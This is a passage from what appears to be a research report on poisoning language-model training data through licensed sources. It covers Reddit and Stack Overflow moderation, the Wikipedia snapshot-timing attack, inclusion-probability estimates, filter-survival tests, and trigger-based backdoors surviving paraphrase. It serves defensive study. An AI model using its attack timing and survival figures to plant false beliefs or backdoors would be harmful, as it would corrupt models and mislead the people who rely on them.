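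*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) describes what followed. Most independent Reddit apps closed, and moderators lost features that the official app did not have. Thousands of communities closed to the public in protest, and Reddit replaced moderators of large ones who refused to reopen. Reddit lost some experienced moderators this way, though no one seems to have measured how much worse moderation became.

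BotDefense, a volunteer project, kept a shared ban list of spam bots that other moderators could use. It added 10,070 accounts to the list in January 2023. In May, after Reddit had cut off Pushshift, an outside archive of posts that the project relied on, it added 5,517, and the project closed that summer. The 45 per cent fall may partly reflect an ordinary change in the number of bots, since it compares only two months, but the project's volunteers, who were well placed to know, blamed the loss of the archive.

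Data from Sun and colleagues suggest a milder effect on the site as a whole. Posts by known bots fell almost to zero just after the July 2023 change, then partly recovered. Bots that helped with moderation and other routine services stayed fairly steady throughout. The number of active bots had begun to fall more than a year before the charges, so the API change can't be the only cause. AutoModerator made up for much of the lost bot activity, but Sun and colleagues note that a site that depends on one program is more exposed to an outage or an attack than one with many independent tools.

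The figures from La Cava and colleagues give only a hint of trouble. Two of the highest monthly shares of machine-written comments, in r/askscience and r/malefashionadvice, occurred in July 2023. The researchers attribute that year's rises to the release of better models, which is the simpler explanation.

The closure now under way goes further, because it will end public access to the interface that the 2023 promise covered. Rijo reports that 14,000 apps had registered by early October 2026 to move to Devvit, Reddit's own app platform, and Reddit is offering $1 million to help developers move. Moderators who relied on RSS feeds to alert them to new posts had to switch to an app that sends alerts to the chat services Discord and Slack.

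Reddit has also promised not to change how any community enforces its rules until it has tested the replacements with moderators. Some moderators are sceptical. ZURB's *Reddit mods* quotes one who wrote that "Automod is load bearing" and found that Rules Hub could enforce only two of the community's eight rules. This is one community's complaint about an early version, so it is weak evidence.

The closure will also hinder some attackers, because bots that post through the public API will lose access on the same day as bots that remove spam. It won't affect people who type posts into a browser. The likely result is less crude automation, fewer independent people looking for subtle automation, and heavier reliance on Reddit's own systems. In early 2027, some communities will probably have weaker protection than they do now because nobody has rebuilt an old tool. Whether the weakness lasts depends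 on how good the replacements are.

### Reputation, votes and spam hunters on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that share the same rules and software. Anyone with a new account can post an answer. Users earn reputation points when others vote for their posts, and they need 15 points to vote an answer up or report one as spam, 50 to comment on other people's posts and 125 to vote an answer down. An attacker can therefore publish an answer immediately but cannot use newly created accounts to vote for it.

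Users of the site can quickly delete spam, meaning unwanted promotion, but a wrong answer generally stays up. Stack Overflow's *How does spam protection work on Stack Exchange?* (2020) explains that a post disappears automatically once six users have flagged it as spam, and that the site's blocking software then receives details of the post and its author. Users customarily respond to a wrong answer by voting it down, criticising it in a comment or posting a better one.

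Volunteers do much of the spam hunting. Charcoal, an organisation of users, runs a bot called SmokeDetector that scans every new or edited post on the network, about 100,000 a day. The bot reports suspicious posts to a chat room, where volunteers can check and flag them. Since January 2017 the system has also cast up to three of the six flags automatically when its confidence is high, so as few as three more people need to act. In a later draft proposal, Charcoal asked to raise the limit to five, so that one more person would be enough.

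Charcoal says that some of its detection rules are over 99 per cent accurate, meaning that nearly every post they flag is spam. This figure doesn't measure how much spam the rules miss.

Stack Overflow has since added its own detector, which converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with known spam. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that spam now stays up for half as long as before. In a period that began on 10 December 2025, the detector caught only 100 of the 731 spam posts on Stack Overflow, about one in seven.

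### The package promoted in Stack Overflow answers

In 2024 an attacker spread malicious software through Stack Overflow by answering several programmers' questions with instructions to install an unrelated package from PyPI, the public library of Python code. *PyPI Crypto-Stealer Targets Windows Users, Revives Malware Campaign*, by Sonatype, the security company that discovered the malware, describes a program that steals cryptocurrency from Windows computers and links it to a campaign from the previous year. IT Brew's *Malicious Python packages advertised in Stack Overflow, report finds* (2024) reports at least 264 downloads, practically overnight.

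The total probably overstates the number of victims, since security scanners and sites that mirror the library also download new packages. But it suggests that the answers stayed up long enough to be useful to the attacker, and that a few programmers trusted them even though they did not fit the questions.

These answers were very conspicuous because they repeatedly recommended the same irrelevant package, and security researchers soon noticed them. Stack Overflow now runs a similarity detector designed to catch this pattern. But a single plausible answer that recommends a poor library or an insecure setting would look like an ordinary mistake, so it would have to get past other programmers rather than the spam filters.

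The attacker here also needed only a day, and this case doesn't show that the answers would have lasted the weeks or months a crawler may take to visit.

### Fewer people to check the answers

Checks by other programmers work only if enough of them are active on the site. Stack Overflow has lost most of its activity since chatbots became common, and new questions per month have fallen by more than 90% from their mid-2010s peak.

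This may not weaken the checking. If questions and readers fall by the same proportion, each new answer gets as many readers as before, and the volunteers who remain may be the most committed. Charcoal's bot works equally well on quiet and busy sites.

As the audience shrinks, a post still needs six flags, and Stack Overflow observed in 2020 that spam can linger on the network's smaller sites before it collects them. The archive is also as large as ever, but fewer people now come across the old answers and notice when somebody has added something wrong. Scores become less reliable too, because two votes may come from two friends, while 40 votes are a real test. A developer who keeps answers above a fixed score would therefore be relying on weaker evidence for recent answers than for old ones.

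Volunteers can also withdraw their work. In the summer of 2023, many Stack Overflow moderators went on strike because the company had stopped them from removing answers they suspected a chatbot had written. For some weeks, the site was without many of the volunteers who vetted its content, which the company was about to sell as vetted. After negotiations, the company agreed that moderators could remove such answers again.

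### Editors, freelancers and borrowed articles

Publishers have the strongest barrier of the three, because an employee reads each article before it appears. An outsider who wanted to plant the kettle claim in a national newspaper would have to persuade an editor to commission a piece, or find one of the ways to get text published with little editing.

Editors have published articles by invented freelancers. In August 2025 Press Gazette reported that Wired and Business Insider had removed articles by Margaux Blanchard, a freelance journalist who apparently did not exist. The articles, probably written by a language model, quoted people whom nobody could trace. The fraud came to light when an editor at another magazine received a pitch about a town he could not find on any map. Wired admitted that its article had not been properly fact-checked. Business Insider later removed dozens more personal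 essays published under other doubtful names.

Both titles belong to companies that license their content to OpenAI. The articles show that a false identity and false quotations can pass an editor. However, the motive seems to have been the fee, and the articles were light features that promoted no product or cause. An article that repeatedly praised one brand would have attracted more suspicion, at least where editors check. The method is also slow, because each article must be pitched separately and get past an editor. A poisoner who needs hundreds of documents would do better on a forum.

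Syndication, the practice of selling the same article to several publications, also weakens the barrier, because each buyer tends to trust the seller's editing. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer both printed a summer supplement from the syndication company King Features. Most of the books on its reading list did not exist, because a freelancer had used a chatbot and not checked its output. Although this was not an attack, it put one person's unchecked text into two newspapers. The extra copy may add little to training data, because developers remove duplicates.

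An outsider can place text on a licensed site without deception by buying a sponsored article. The publisher runs the text on the same site as its news, usually with a label such as "paid content", which text extraction could easily drop. There is no public figure for how many publishers exclude such articles from the content they license, so a company licensing the content would be sensible to ask.

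Reader comments are the part of a news site most like a forum, since anyone with an account can usually post. They are probably a poor way to reach a model through a contract, because publishers license their articles, and many keep comments in a separate system run by another company. A web crawler may still collect the comments, but they would then come from the open web rather than the licensed feed.

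### News sites that attackers broke into

Attackers have sometimes bypassed editors by breaking into publishers' systems. In 2020 the security company FireEye described a campaign it named Ghostwriter, which had targeted readers in Lithuania, Latvia and Poland for several years. The attackers broke into news sites' publishing systems and posted invented stories hostile to NATO. In May 2024 a false report that Poland would mobilise 200,000 men appeared on the wire of the Polish Press Agency, whose dispatches go to newsrooms across the country. The government blamed a cyberattack and suspected Russia.

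Such people fall outside this report's definition of an attacker. Because they want immediate public attention, their stories also tend to be dramatic, so editors usually find the stories quickly. The Polish agency soon withdrew its false report, but customers who receive its dispatches live already had a copy.

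## Does text that moderators remove still reach the buyer?

Removing a poisoned post protects a model only if moderators remove it before the buyer copies it, or if the buyer later deletes the copy. Researchers have studied this timing most closely on Wikipedia, where anyone can see the copies and the time of every edit.

### The snapshot-timing attack on Wikipedia

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined how an attacker could exploit predictions of when Wikimedia would copy each article. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if Wikimedia copies the article before they do, the bad edit stays in that copy. The Wikipedia copy used to train Olmo 3 was more than two years old when the model came out.

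At the time, Wikimedia copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in a fixed order, and the whole job took nearly a day. Wikimedia published the start time, and the programs kept much the same pace each time, so an article copied nine hours into one dump would be copied about nine hours into the next.

Carlini and colleagues worked out the earlier copying times by checking which edits in the public histories had made it into a dump and which had just missed it. They concluded that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the copy. They then searched 18 months of edits for reversals, which they identified by the stock phrases that editors use in their comments. About 32 per cent of the reversals came more than an hour after the edit.

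To combine the two results, they imagined one bad edit to each article, made at the best moment. They counted an edit as a failure if it came after the earliest time the program might have copied the article, and allowed for the chance that editors would undo it before the latest such time. On average, 6.5 per cent of the edits would have ended up in the dump.

Carlini and colleagues present this figure as a conservative estimate of the share of English Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but it is conservative only about timing. Poisoning that share would mean editing every article within about a day, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia's rate limits and bans would probably prevent it. The figure makes more sense as the chance that a single edit succeeds, about one in fifteen. An attacker targeting only a few articles could improve that chance by repeating an edit after it is reverted.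 The whole result is a calculation, because the researchers thought it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia and made no edits.

They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages, and 22 of those Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. The results ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

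### What Wikimedia changed

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. Wikimedia could copy articles in random order over a full day, so that an attacker would have to keep an edit in place for much longer. They estimated that this would protect 89.5 per cent of articles, given that editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold back each copy and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Editors made half of their reversals within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day.

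Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. It has since rebuilt its dumps, but apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), an entry in the public task tracker, gives the aim as a more dependable service. In January 2026 Wikimedia also abruptly dropped the mid-month dump, which led one user to complain in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) that workflows had broken. Neither entry mentions poisoning, random order or a holding period.

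An attacker can now target only 12 dumps a year instead of 24, but their dates are public. The new exports draw on a table of current articles that Wikimedia updates daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025), so the old method of predicting when an article will be copied may not work on them. An older job that copies current articles was to continue alongside them. The 6.5 per cent estimate therefore describes a system that Wikimedia has partly replaced, and the new one has no comparable estimate.

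Some bad edits last so long that their timing relative to a dump hardly matters. The Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, counted 467 million reversed edits across all of Wikimedia's sites. Of these, 55 per cent were undone within 48 hours, and 13 per cent lasted more than a year. Much of the difference from the English figures probably comes from the method. The count includes every edit that was later undone, even honest ones, and small dictionary sites have some of the slowest reversals. It still suggests that many unwanted edits would get through even if a dump were delayed by a day.

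### Live streams and periodic exports

A buyer with a live stream copies every post almost as soon as it appears, so an attacker doesn't need to predict when the copy will be made. A buyer who receives bulk files gets only what is still on the site when the platform makes the file.

Suppose, with assumed times, that somebody posts the Tarnwick claim at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday and a moderator removes it six hours later. A live stream has already delivered it. A weekly export made on Sunday night does not contain it, though an export made at noon that Tuesday would have. If the time of posting has nothing to do with the time of the export, the chance of being caught is simple to work out:

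P(copied) = hours the post stays up ÷ hours between exports, up to a maximum of 1

For the kettle post and a weekly export, that is 6 ÷ 168, or 3.6 per cent. The table applies the same formula to other schedules and to a post that lasts three days.

| Delivery | Removed after 6 hours | Removed after 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Live stream | Certain | Certain |
| Hourly file | Certain | Certain |
| Daily export | 25% | Certain |
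| Weekly export | 3.6% | 43% |
| Monthly export (30 days) | 0.8% | 10% |

An attacker who knew the export schedule could beat the lower figures, as on Wikipedia.

For *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), researchers saved comments from Reddit's live public stream as people posted them, then asked Reddit a day later which ones moderators had removed. Over ten months from May 2016, they collected 4.6 million removed comments. Readers of the site saw only the word "removed" in place of each comment, but the researchers still had the text.

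A licensed stream probably works in a similar way, since Google receives Reddit posts in real time through Reddit's Data API. It is unclear whether Reddit sends a post before or after AutoModerator checks it. If AutoModerator checks posts first, the stream would leave out the crudest spam but probably not the kettle claim.

The same researchers chose a one-day wait because earlier work had found that moderators remove most rule-breaking comments within 24 hours. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) found that removals were most frequent in the first three days. It rechecked 452,000 comments after more than two months and found that 93 per cent of the removed ones had gone by the seventh day. An export limited to posts at least a week old would therefore leave out nearly everything that moderators remove. An ordinary weekly export would include more of that text, because it also covers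 posts written an hour earlier.

These studies cover only text that moderators eventually took down. A plausible falsehood that nobody notices reaches the buyer no matter when the data is delivered. Comments from the 13 surviving accounts in the Zurich experiment could have reached a buyer this way.

A buyer with a live stream may also have received most of the comments from the other 21 accounts, unless Reddit's spam filters hid them immediately. If that buyer never checked for removals, the first factor in the inclusion formula would be close to one instead of the 0.38 estimated from the surviving accounts. But developers usually assemble training data weeks or months after people wrote it, so the buyer can bring the factor back to 0.38 by discarding removed posts just before training. That buyer may then include less removed text than one who stores weekly files and never learns which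 posts were later removed.

Wikimedia Enterprise documents its feed in much more detail than Reddit does. Its *Some of the content that came through the Realtime feed was vandalized* explains that bad text can arrive and that the stream will send a new version once editors have dealt with it. The stream also announces deleted pages, which "should be removed from a mirrored dataset", according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are the differences between the Realtime streaming event types*. This works well for a customer who keeps one current copy of each article, but a customer who stores every version as a separate document would keep the vandalised one as well.

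Since May 2024, the feed has also included a score for how likely editors are to undo each edit, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *API Changelog*. The score is a rough guide. In an example that Wikimedia Enterprise published, an edit to the article on the 2024 Olympics was given a 72 per cent chance of reversal, although its editor, who had made 1,632 edits, was only trying to simplify part of a table. The buyer has to decide whether to take such an edit or wait.

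### What buyers must do when a post disappears

In May 2024, Reddit published rules for companies that license its content. Pixel Envy's *Reddit's Partner Policies, Applicable to 'A.I.' Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* quotes Reddit's summary, which requires partners to respect users' decisions to delete their posts. The requirement also covers "any content we remove for violating our Content Policy". The Content Policy applies to the whole site, and the summary does not mention posts that volunteer moderators remove under their own communities' rules.

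In its June 2025 complaint against Anthropic, Reddit said that licensees must connect to a Compliance API, which notifies them when users delete posts or comments, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*.

| Who takes the post down | Must buyers respect it? | How the buyer finds out |
|---|---|---|
| The author | Yes | Compliance API |
| Reddit, under its Content Policy | Yes | Not public |
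| Volunteer moderators, under community rules | Not mentioned | Not public |

The gap in the last row matters most for the kettle claim. A moderator is the person most likely to remove it, and a single false sentence about limescale probably doesn't break any site-wide rule. Reddit designed these duties to protect its users' privacy, so the clearest one applies when authors delete their own posts, which a poisoner has no reason to do. If Reddit recognised a whole campaign as spam or manipulation, it could remove the posts under its Content Policy, and the duty would then apply.

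The paid contracts are not public, but some evidence suggests that they match the published policy. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, told reporters that the agreements let the company enforce "the right to delete your content" (Fortune, 2025). However, both his remark and the complaint come from a lawsuit in which Reddit benefits if licensed use looks orderly. LexBlog interprets the complaint as an attempt to highlight the consequences of using the data without a licence.

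Stack Exchange's position is different because its users publish under a Creative Commons licence, which they cannot revoke for copies that others already hold. In May 2024 some users tried to delete or deface their answers in protest at the deal with OpenAI, and moderators restored the text and suspended several accounts. The licence doesn't require anyone who has copied a post to delete it if the site later removes it. A paid OverflowAPI contract could add that requirement, but the announcements of the deals with Google and OpenAI don't mention one.

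A buyer with a clear duty to delete removed text may still fail to do so. *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* reports that Pushshift, the outside archive that BotDefense relied on, struggled to keep up with deletion requests, and that some people used it specifically to find deleted messages. A large developer has more money and staff than Pushshift had, but it also has many more copies to find.

### Why deletion does not reach a trained model

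After each batch of text in pretraining, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model predicts that text slightly better. Later batches adjust the same numbers again, so the finished model doesn't store the kettle post in a separate place. Deleting the post from the dataset therefore changes only the models that the developer trains afterwards.

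The reliable remedy is to return to a version of the model from before it learnt from the post and retrain it without that post. For a large model, that could mean repeating weeks or months of work. Researchers are developing quicker methods, known as machine unlearning, which adjust a finished model to behave as though it had never learnt from certain text, but it is difficult to prove that they have removed every effect of the text. A developer is unlikely to use either approach for one post about kettles, but might for a known campaign.

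Deleting the post from the dataset can be difficult too. A notice presumably identifies a post by its number on the site. If the developer used a model to rewrite the post as an exam question, as happened with Reddit posts for Olmo 3, the notice is useful only if the developer kept that number with the question. Replies may also quote the claim, even to correct it, and removing the post leaves those replies on the site.

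### What the contracts leave unknown

The public documents do not make clear whether buyers are told when a moderator removes a post. A buyer could check by requesting the post from Reddit again before training, if its contract allows that. The documents also give no deadline for deleting a post. A notice that arrives a week after a training run begins may be too late to keep the post out of that model, even if the buyer follows the contract exactly.

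It is also unclear whether the duty to delete covers rewritten copies and finished models, or only the stored posts. Reddit has not described how it checks whether buyers comply. The Compliance API can notify a buyer that somebody has deleted a post, but Reddit would have to audit the buyer, or rely on its word, to confirm that every copy was gone.

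## How much planted text survives the filters used on crawled web pages?

A post that stays up and reaches a developer still has to get through text extraction and filtering. Outsiders can test this step for crawled pages because the makers of some open models publish their filters. Developers publish much less about how they process text they buy, so crawled pages are the baseline for judging that processing.

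The fullest estimate comes from Graf and colleagues, who studied comments that strangers leave on ordinary web pages. They took pages from a December 2025 release of Common Crawl, replaced comments with planted ones and ran the altered pages through the filters used for Olmo 3's training data, without posting anything on real sites. The planted comments were questions with answers, about 37 words long on average.

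### Three probabilities

The estimate multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the comment has got through the step before:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments and removed the rest along with menus and page code. The filters then kept 5.5 per cent of the pages, after the rule-based filters passed 28.8 per cent, the language filter passed 40.4 per cent of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1 per cent of the pages still left. A filter for duplicate documents made no difference.

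| Step | Gets through | Running total, any page | Running total, page with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page takes comments | 3.4% | 3.4% | 100% |
| Text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% | 71.9% |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% | 20.7% |
| Language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% | 8.4% |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% | 3.9% |

The result is 0.13 per cent, or about one page in 750. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 per cent, but its own factors multiply to 0.13.)

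Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 collection, which is 0.067 per cent of documents. But 0.13 per cent is a ceiling, because an attacker would have to comment on every page that takes comments to reach it. A monthly Common Crawl release holds roughly 2 billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a report by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. Reaching the ceiling for one month's crawl would therefore take nearly 70 million comments.

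### The chance on a page that takes comments

The 3.4 per cent measures how common comment sections are on the web, not the effect of filtering. An attacker would skip pages without one. On a page that takes comments, the chance that planted text survives is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 per cent.

Graf and colleagues estimate how many pages an attacker would need by dividing the number of poisoned documents wanted by the inclusion probability. For 250 documents, a number they take from earlier research on backdoors, that comes to nearly 190,000 pages. Only about 6,300 of those pages would have comments, so the attacker would have to write about that many.

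Other gaps in the estimate make the attack look easier than it is. Graf and colleagues counted pages that showed signs of a comment system, whether or not the site would publish a stranger's comment. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23 per cent let people post without an account. The estimate also leaves out spam filters and site owners who delete comments, and it starts from pages that Common Crawl had already copied. The 4 per cent therefore covers only the third factor in this report's formula, survival in processing. The chances that a comment stays up and that a crawler collects it would reduce the total further.

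For an English-language forum, however, about 10 per cent is probably a fairer baseline than 4 per cent. The language filter removes most pages because they are in other languages, and an English page should nearly always pass it. Without that step, the chance of survival rises to 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.471, or about 10 per cent, assuming that English pages pass the remaining steps at the same rate as other pages.

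### Why planted comments do almost as well as real ones

The filters kept 5.5 per cent of pages with planted comments, compared with 7.2 per cent of pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant.

The likely reason is that the filters score whole documents, as described earlier. Suppose the claim about Tarnwick kettles is a 37-word comment under a 1,000-word article on hard water. The comment makes up less than 4 per cent of the text and barely changes the page's length, its share of symbols or the amount of repetition. The quality classifier is a small, fast program that scores the page from its words without working out what they assert. When Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, survival did not improve significantly.

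*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines a page's quality as a classifier's prediction of how useful the page will be for pretraining, which is only a stand-in for the model's later benchmark scores. DCLM, a set of open tools that Olmo 3 largely followed, uses explanations from Reddit's ELI5 forum as examples of good text. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), these explanations are the answers that Reddit users voted to the top. Reddit votes therefore influence which pages the filter keeps from the rest of the web.

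The pass mark can also be very low. In one example, Graf and colleagues planted a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page scored about 0.003 out of 1, above the pass mark of 0.00001 for its topic. A filter this lenient removes only the worst pages.

Cost explains much of this. Ettinger and colleagues spent about $11,300 on computing to run the first filtering stage for Olmo 3, or less than five cents per million documents. Length rules alone removed 40 per cent of the documents, and rules about symbols removed another 22 per cent. Checking the claims in each document would need a much larger model and cost many times more.

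### Results from other filters

Independent tests have since found the same weakness in other public pipelines. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied Poison Fountain, a web service that feeds AI crawlers fluent text and code with deliberate mistakes. They collected 2,000 of its responses in August 2026. Three researchers checked a sample of 322 and found at least one error, such as an invented fact or broken logic, in 68 per cent. The team then ran the text through three public pipelines, along with ordinary crawled pages and genuine technical documentation, which Poison Fountain's output resembles.

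| Pipeline | Poison Fountain text kept | Ordinary crawled pages kept | Genuine documentation kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| C4 | 50.8% | 15.3% | 55.3% |
| DCLM | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text survived filtering more often than ordinary pages in two of the three pipelines, mostly because only 28 per cent of the ordinary pages were in English. Genuine documentation is a more informative comparison. C4 kept about half of each, while FineWeb kept more of the poisoned text than of the documentation. The pipelines removed poisoned text mostly because of its formatting, and the same rule removed even more of the documentation.

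The strictness that makes DCLM look like the best defence had little to do with detecting poison. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran its quality classifier on its own, 42.6 per cent of the Poison Fountain text scored above the pass mark, compared with 11.2 per cent of real English pages from the crawl. A developer who loosened the formatting rules and relied on the classifier would have let in a great deal of false text.

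Code survived at an even higher rate. A public pipeline for source code kept 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub. Two-thirds of the poisoned samples in the check contained errors. The pipeline handles files from code repositories, so the result may not carry over to the short snippets on Stack Overflow. But it suggests that checking whether code is well formed won't catch an answer that recommends something harmful.

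The filters also let through poison that researchers had already shown to work on models. For three published attacks, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compared each poisoned document with its clean original. The two versions' survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned version survived more often.

Filters differ in how much forum text they keep. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text by type of page. Comment sections, a category that includes discussion forums, made up 8.3 per cent. DCLM's classifier raised that share to 12.4 per cent, while FineWeb-Edu, which scores pages for educational value, cut it to 4.4 per cent. Both filters increased the share of question-and-answer sites. A planted answer on such a site may therefore be more likely to survive either filter than a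 comment in an ordinary discussion.

Newer pipelines examine text more closely but still don't test whether it is true. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a model that scores each document for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and drops any document that scores poorly on even one. This step reduced 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. The safety score might catch dangerous advice, but the kettle claim could score well on all four. Developers may also filter subjects differently. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses quality classifiers for English, science and code pages but not for mathematics.

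### Which kinds of poison survive rewriting

If a developer rewrites pages before training, planted text must also survive the rewriting. Graf and colleagues tested this with the four kinds of poison that Zhang, Rando and colleagues used in their 2024 experiments. For each kind, they took more than 250 poisoned documents that had already passed every filter, split them into paragraphs and asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

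| Poison | What had to survive | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| False comparison, such as one brand being better than its rival | The claim | 65.3% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The answer's content | 70.0% |
| | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | Both trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition after a trigger | The repeated text | 1.0% |

The results make sense because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning and changes the wording. Gibberish has no meaning to keep, and exact repetition depends entirely on wording. The harmful answers mostly survived without their trigger, so the model might still learn something bad from them, but it wouldn't learn to give them in response to the trigger.

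Rewriting therefore protects fairly well against backdoors that rely on odd strings of characters, but poorly against belief manipulation. If a developer trained only on rewritten text, a false comparison planted on a page with comments would have about a 2.6 per cent chance of getting through (0.65 × 4 per cent). A developer who also trained on the original pages would lose even that protection. The test used one rewriting model and one instruction, and a different instruction might have kept more or less of the poison.

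### How far the baseline applies

Most of these figures come from simulations, and a real campaign could do better or worse than they suggest. DFRLab's tests offer a rough check. The lab gave Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentences of known articles to see whether the model would continue them word for word. It couldn't get the model to reproduce any of the nearly 10,000 pages that Common Crawl had archived from one site in the Russian influence campaign Doppelgänger. The model did reproduce, almost verbatim, an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had copied at least 17 times in 2023.

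The test can miss poisoned text that was in the training data, since models mostly reproduce passages that appeared there many times. A model could also learn the gist of Doppelgänger's stories without being able to reproduce them. The campaigns' text was whole pages on their own sites, which filters may treat differently from a comment on someone else's page. Still, the two cases show that what happens to archived text can vary widely.

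Commercial developers may use stricter or looser filters than the public ones, and they may crawl different pages. Graf and colleagues list their reliance on a single pipeline as a limitation. That reliance matters, because in *Anti-AI in the Wild* the share of the same false text that survived ranged from 0.1 to 50.8 per cent. The 4 per cent is a rough guide to what one careful, well-documented pipeline lets through.

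The estimate applies least well to the sites that sell their text. About 85 per cent of the pages with comments ran on WordPress, the software behind many blogs and small websites, while the two most common forum programs together accounted for less than 1 per cent. Reddit, which blocks most crawlers, is probably almost absent from the sample. Pages on Reddit and Stack Overflow consist mainly of users' posts, and a licensed feed can deliver each post as a separate record. If a developer filters those records one at a time, a good article around a planted post can no longer help it pass, and a single sentence about kettles might be too short to pass by itself.

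## Is licensed text filtered more lightly than crawled text?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclose that they train on text obtained through licences or partnerships, but none of them describes separate filters for it. The makers of open models do publish their filters. For a trusted site, they usually replace the general quality filters with a few rules written for that site, and they often train on its text more than once. Commercial developers may well do the same, but only Apple has published anything suggesting that it does.

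### What the largest developers disclose

The main documents are the summaries of training content that EU law requires and the model cards that developers issue with new models. The most recent relevant ones include OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, Meta's summary for Muse Spark, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025).

| Developer | Licensed or partner text | Filtering described | Separate filters for licensed text |
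|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, "through partnerships" | Whole text mixture, for quality and safety | None described |
| Anthropic | Yes, in its EU summary for Claude Opus 5 | Removal of duplicates, and classification | None described |
| Google | Yes, under commercial licences | Removal of duplicates, safety filters, quality filters | None described |
| Meta | Yes | Cleaning, filtering, summarising and ratings | None described |

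OpenAI's wording comes closest to a claim of equal treatment. The company describes its public data, partner data, synthetic data and human-written text together as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". It later mentions filters again for public datasets and crawled pages, but for private third-party datasets it says only that it obtains the data lawfully. This omission is weak evidence of lighter filtering, because the general statement already covers partner data.

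OpenAI also did not give a direct answer to the EU form's yes-or-no question on whether the developer has signed commercial licences with rightsholders. It ticked "Other" and described its broad partnerships instead. It ticked "yes" for private datasets obtained in other ways. A reader cannot tell which entry would cover a forum's feed.

Anthropic says in its notice on model training that it buys some datasets or obtains them by agreement, and that how long it keeps data depends partly on limits agreed with the suppliers. So it must keep some track of which supplier a text came from, and a developer that can do that could also filter by supplier. Anthropic does not disclose whether it filters this way.

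Google's card describes filtering irrelevant or harmful content "on a case-by-case basis". This might mean that Google chooses filters for each source, which could allow it to treat licensed text separately, or only that it judges each kind of harmful content separately. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) uses softer wording, stating that the company's processing "may also involve" such filtering. Both documents concern the Gemini 3 generation. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page also lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026.

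Meta gives a single description of its cleaning that covers all its datasets. On its public page about training data, Meta mentions removing duplicates and low-quality content and adding labels for topic, safety or relevance. In its EU summary, Meta also mentions summarising text, which matters more to a poisoner because a summary of the forum post about Tarnwick kettles would lose the poster's wording but probably keep the false claim. Meta also trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts, which it doesn't need to license.

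The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, complains in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content. Readers can't tell from that wording whether Microsoft used them.

### Why disclosure laws have not settled it

The EU form has no field for quality filters. Its section on data processing covers only copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, plus an optional box for anything else. OpenAI and Anthropic both entered "not applicable" or its abbreviation in that box. The European Commission describes the form as a "common minimal baseline", so developers can add more, but the largest ones have seldom done so.

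California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires more disclosure from developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians. According to Goodwin (2025), a law firm, developers must disclose whether datasets are purchased or licensed, and how and why they cleaned or modified them. A developer that disclosed both for each dataset would show whether it cleans licensed text differently from crawled text.

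So far, developers have described their training data in general terms. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers processing in one sentence, about using "a variety of techniques" to improve its models' performance and accuracy. Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a specific dataset, and expects other developers to copy their approach. According to a legal update published by Mondaq, Google has also filed its documentation, and the law sets no specific penalty for failing to comply.

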